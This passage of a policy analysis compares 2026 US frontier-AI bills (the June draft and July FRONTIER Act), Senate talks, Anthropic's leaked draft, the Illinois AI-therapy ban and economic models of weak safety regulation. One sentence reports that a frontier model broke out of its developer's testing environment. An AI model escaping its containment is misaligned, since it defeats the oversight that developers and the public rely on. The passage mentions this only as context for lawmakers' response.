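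Software developers got a more concrete benefit. The government could give grants to maintainers of widely used open-source software, and large AI developers would have had to give those maintainers access to their models to find security flaws. Helping maintainers find these flaws is itself a safety measure, since criminals exploit them.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the effects on state laws. Federal versions would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. AB 2013, the training-data law that helps authors, would be overridden entirely. State laws on labour, copyright and the use of AI would remain in force.

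The offer to workers failed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, and Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. Their unions represent few office workers, but the coverage mentions no support from other unions. NetChoice, a technology industry group, thought the audits put trade secrets at risk. Safety groups liked the audits but not the preemption.

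### The FRONTIER Act, July 2026

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the two texts, using the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill and the Canary Institute's commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026). The Canary Institute was preparing suggestions for the sponsors when it wrote the commentary.

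| Measure | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Published safety plan, audits, outside judgement of the plan | The same, plus government power to suspend a model |
| Coverage | Main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Basic duties for anyone who trains a model above a set amount of computing; heavier duties in two higher tiers |
| Enforcement | $100 million a year for the regulator; protection for whistleblowers | No budget and no whistleblower protection; fines of up to $10 million a day for defying a suspension |
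| Timing | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Preemption | All state laws aimed at model development, for three years | State rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| Workers | Layoff notices, forecasts, study of an aid programme | Nothing |

The July bill widened coverage in one way and narrowed it in another. Under the June draft, a rich laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations, and the July bill closed that gap. But the strictest duty, continuous assessment by an outside body, now applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Canary Institute estimates that about five companies meet both thresholds. A developer with $2 billion in revenue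 and $4 billion in spending would have needed continuous assessment under the June draft but would need only a yearly audit under the July bill.

The bill's largest change is the power to suspend a model. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That limit matters because the Commerce Department has already acted without such a law. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare described in October 2026.

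### What did the sponsors trade?

The June bill contained both the worker provisions and broad preemption. The July version dropped the worker provisions and narrowed the preemption, which suggests that the sponsors had offered the provisions to get the preemption. Canary Institute's author guesses the same, calling the deleted sections "horse-trading machinery". The safety terms do not fit a trade with workers. They were stricter on several points in July, as they could be if the sponsors had loosened them in June in exchange for the worker provisions, but nothing in either text links the two, and workers had no reason to want weak audits.

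Other explanations are at least as good. In the week the sponsors introduced the bill, a frontier model broke out of its developer's testing environment. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the incident in a statement published in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Another, Scott Peters of California, credited advice from researchers and campaigners. A shorter bill also has to pass through fewer committees. And the sponsors could address worries about jobs through a separate bill, which Obernolte had introduced in April to set up a commission on AI and the economy, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026).

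Reactions to the bills are more informative than their texts. In June Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group's response to the July bill, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), was much warmer. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the "strongest federal frontier bill to date", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The narrower preemption and the new suspension power brought the bill closer to what safety groups wanted. The worker provisions had not won over the union leaders. Authors probably gained too, because AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophic risk and so seems to fall outside the narrower preemption.

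The July bill dropped one term from the safety part of the June draft along with the bargaining material. That term would have protected employees of AI companies from retaliation for reporting violations, with reinstatement and double back pay. Under the July bill, an engineer who sees a company hide a dangerous test result could still report it, but could lose their job for doing so.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

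Senate negotiators proposed stronger safety rules than the House sponsors did. In September 2026 John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites Reuters reporting based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

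A duty of care can demand more than a compliance audit, because a court could find a company's plan careless even if an auditor confirmed that the company followed it. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill looked possible within a week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the concerns of Maria Cantwell, the committee's lead Democrat, and a wider dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

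None of the reported disputes concerned workers, publishers or professions. The proposed deal seems to have been a national rule for the industry in return for stronger federal powers over it. But there was no published text and the accounts relied on a handful of people, so they could have missed a side benefit.

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. The bill would benefit the AI companies, which are the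 entrants in this case.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois protected one profession without a bargain. A law that took effect in August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI in the state unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but it may not talk to clients as a therapist would or write treatment plans without a professional's review. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law, which protects its members' work.

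The Illinois law addresses a real danger. A chatbot may agree with a suicidal person when it should challenge them or call for help, and unlike a licensed therapist, it doesn't answer to a board that can take away its licence. But the law may not address this danger well, because it applies to products that offer therapy, while many people in distress use general-purpose chatbots that don't. After the law passed, the maker of Ash, an app built for mental health, stopped serving people in Illinois. Some of its users there have probably turned to general chatbots, which may be worse at helping them.

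The law also makes no exception for a product with good evidence behind it, just as no crash record could have lifted the fixed cap on robotaxis in Washington. In a trial of 210 adults published in March 2025, people who used a therapy chatbot designed at Dartmouth improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial does not show that a chatbot is safe without supervision. It does suggest a better rule, which would allow a product that passes such trials to be used under similar supervision.

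The June draft and the July bill would both leave this law in place, because they preserve state rules on how people use AI. But they would override the frontier safety laws of three states. So state rules that protect a profession's work would survive, while those aimed at catastrophes would be replaced by whatever Congress enacted.

### What carries over from the earlier cases?

Deals with displaced incumbents tended to tighten safety rules where the technology was legal by default, as frontier AI is. That is a reason for optimism about such deals, but preemption of state laws complicates it. If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay, so the default is a modest set of rules that may grow.

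Whether federal preemption protects the public better depends on how long it lasts and how fast states would otherwise tighten their rules. As a rough illustration, suppose that state rules have a stringency of 4 today and would tighten by 1 a year, and that a federal law would set stringency at 6. The federal law is stricter for two years, equal in the third and looser after that. Over three years, stringency adds up to 18 under the federal law and 15 under state rules, so a preemption clause that expires after three years leaves the public better protected. Over ten years, the totals are 60 under the federal law and 85 under state rules. If the states would never have tightened their rules, the federal law is stricter throughout.

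The answer therefore depends mainly on how fast states would act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This suggests that states would tighten their rules slowly, although a serious accident could quickly change that. The federal rule might also weaken over time, because the July bill would let officials raise the thresholds for its duties, which would exempt more companies. Canary Institute wants officials to have the power to lower the thresholds instead.

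Groups displaced by AI also know less about its main danger than taxi drivers or pilots knew about the dangers in their industries. A novelist or an accountant has no special knowledge of how a model might help someone develop a pathogen. Software engineers are the main exception, since they see how attackers break into systems, and several of the most serious scenarios involve cyberattacks.

Regulators also have no equivalent of a robotaxi fleet's crash record for frontier AI. If AI catastrophes happened once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first three years would still be 74 per cent, so a quiet start would be weak evidence of safety. Rules for frontier AI have to rely on tests, incident reports and near misses, which makes enforcement powers and honest employees more important than they were for robotaxis.

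Lawmakers can grant benefits on pay and copyright without changing the rules on bioweapons, because the issues have so little to do with each other. Taxi compensation in Quebec worked this way. The likelier harm is that a large fight over training data or layoffs could crowd out safety, because committees have limited time. Stan reports that Cruz similarly cancelled a vote on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety legislation. And if union votes supplied the majority, the sponsors would no longer need the members who care most about audits.

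### Can a weak rule make AI less safe?

Two formal models lead to different answers. In both, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and another firm, such as a software company making a medical assistant, adapts it for customers.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) suppose that the two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the adapting firm invests further. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the product's safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

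In an invented example of this mechanism, two companies split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 4, and each company pays the square of its own contribution. Another unit is worth 2 to each company, so each contributes 1, the point where its marginal cost is also 2. The product has a safety of 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8 and puts the duty on the adapting firm alone. The product already exceeds this level, at 2, but the developer can now add no safety, because the law requires the firm to make up the whole 1.8. The developer then earns 3.6 instead of 3. The firm earns 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36, which is still better than abandoning the product. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.8.

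A stricter or better-placed rule avoids this. If the finished product must reach 2.5, safety rises to 2.5, because the developer must contribute a little to keep the adapting firm in business. If the developer must supply at least 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and earns 3.36. Both do better than with no rule, since each benefits from the other's extra effort. Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings, provided the developer would have invested something in safety without a rule and the adapting firm would still make a profit.

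Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In this model, several firms compete for customers, and accidents become rarer as they collect more data for safety training. If each firm wants its product to have 100 units of safety training and the developer has supplied 60, each firm adds 40. A legal minimum of 80 changes nothing, and a minimum of 120 makes the firms add 60 unless the developer supplies more. The developer never supplies less than it would without the rule.

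Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters a good deal. Tsoy's developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so a firm facing a lot of repair work will pay less for the AI model. In the earlier model, the developer has already secured its share of revenue and can leave the work to its partner. Small software firms that buy access to a finished AI model at the going price look more like Tsoy's case, while a large company that signs a long partnership before the AI model exists looks more like the earlier one.

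Strict rules have a drawback in Tsoy's model too, because they reduce profits and may lead firms to stop using the AI model or the developer to leave the market. Moderate requirements on the developer raise safety and can also increase the industry's total profit, because the developer otherwise invests too little in safety. It bears the cost of making every customer's product safer but collects only part of the benefit.

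Neither model covers the worst risks. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes, and both models assume that someone in the market gains from safety and will pay for it. But most victims of a pandemic that an AI model helped cause would not be customers of the company that built it. The market therefore has less incentive to prevent one than either model implies, which strengthens the case for placing duties on the developer itself.

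The models also show a risk in preemption. The July bill would bar states from imposing certain duties on developers but leave them free to regulate firms that use AI. Canary Institute points out that this bar does not depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the bar would remain, leaving only state rules on downstream firms to cover those duties. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, regulating only downstream firms can backfire.

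Software firms therefore have a reason to support duties on developers. In the example, a weak rule aimed only at the adapting firm cut that firm's earnings from 3 to 0.36. Software firms' interests would match the public's, as insurers' interests did in the 2015 ride-hailing deal.

### The case for a broad coalition, and the case against

A broad coalition could get a law passed. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored both House texts, called the FRONTIER Act imperfect but wanted something that can "actually pass this Congress". Unions and publishers have members in every state, unlike groups worried about bioweapons. The public would gain if their support made a law more likely to pass and they asked for nothing that affected audits or suspension powers.

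However, they would want more than a study. Paying 100,000 displaced workers $10,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, ten times what the June draft set aside for the regulator. Every budget committee would notice a sum that large, and the safety budget could easily be lost in the dispute over it.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central AI regulator using public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with incentives of their own. AI threatens teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, which together are among the strongest lobbies in the country. A central regulator would give them all a single place to ask for delays and restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with a professional's work. Ball adds that conflicts between consumers and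 threatened trades are political, so legislators should settle them openly instead of handing them to a technical agency.

The Illinois law partly supports this argument. A profession did secure its work with a safety rule, but through a legislature, without any AI regulator to lobby. Ball's worry applies best to an agency with general powers over AI. An official who can act only on a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, could do little to help a bar association protect its members' work.

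Ball would instead let private bodies compete to certify developers. Developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This benefits the entrant, but it weakens enforcement through lawsuits to gain enforcement through certification. A developer that picks its own certifier may look for a lenient one, although Ball proposes safeguards against this. The June draft combined private checking with a government licence, but it shielded the checkers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which removed one reason for them to be thorough.

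Ball and his opponents agree that funding is a problem. He expects Congress to underfund any government AI agency, citing the bureau that enforces chip export controls, which uses outdated computer systems. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal staff to enforce it, "it's just words on paper". The July bill provides no money.

Safety advocates have a different objection to a broad deal: they would have to accept preemption of state laws in exchange. Carson argued that the June draft turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling. LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill moved toward LawAI's position on both points. The remaining dispute is whether a national rule with a suspension power is worth giving up the states' ability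 to go further on audits and reporting. The ten-year calculation above shows how much the answer depends on a guess about the states.

### Designing the bargain

Sponsors who want the support of displaced groups should settle the safety terms first, as Congress did with the acid rain cap. An AI bill has no emissions total to set, but its sponsors can publish the audit, reporting and suspension terms before they negotiate over jobs or copyright, so that anyone can see whether a later draft weakens them.

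Benefits for workers and creators should go in a separate bill, or a separate part of the same bill, with their own budget and agency. The Labor Department can run an aid programme, and the officials who decide whether to suspend a model should have no say in who receives aid. Separate bills make the promise of benefits less credible, since Congress could pass one without the other. Linking the bills, as California did with ride-hailing in 2025, solves that problem but protects only the parties to the deal, so the safety terms should be settled before the deal is made.

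Preemption should cover only the subjects on which the federal law sets real duties, and it should lapse if a court strikes those duties down. Canary Institute says one sentence would be enough to do this. An end date would also help, because it would force Congress to compare its rule with what the states would do by then. The July bill improved on the June draft's overly broad scope but dropped its end date. A good clause would combine the July scope with the June end date.

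The duties should apply to both developers and the firms that adapt their models, and officials should be able to lower thresholds as well as raise them. Restoring the whistleblower protection would cost the government little. A budget of $100 million a year would cost more, but that is small compared with the $10 billion a company must spend on AI over three years before the strictest duties apply to it.

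For the professions, legislators could write rules that loosen as evidence arrives. Illinois could license a therapy chatbot that had passed controlled trials, require a human to take over when a user mentions suicide, and collect reports of harm from general chatbots as well. Social workers would lose some of their protected market, and the state might have to offer them something in return.
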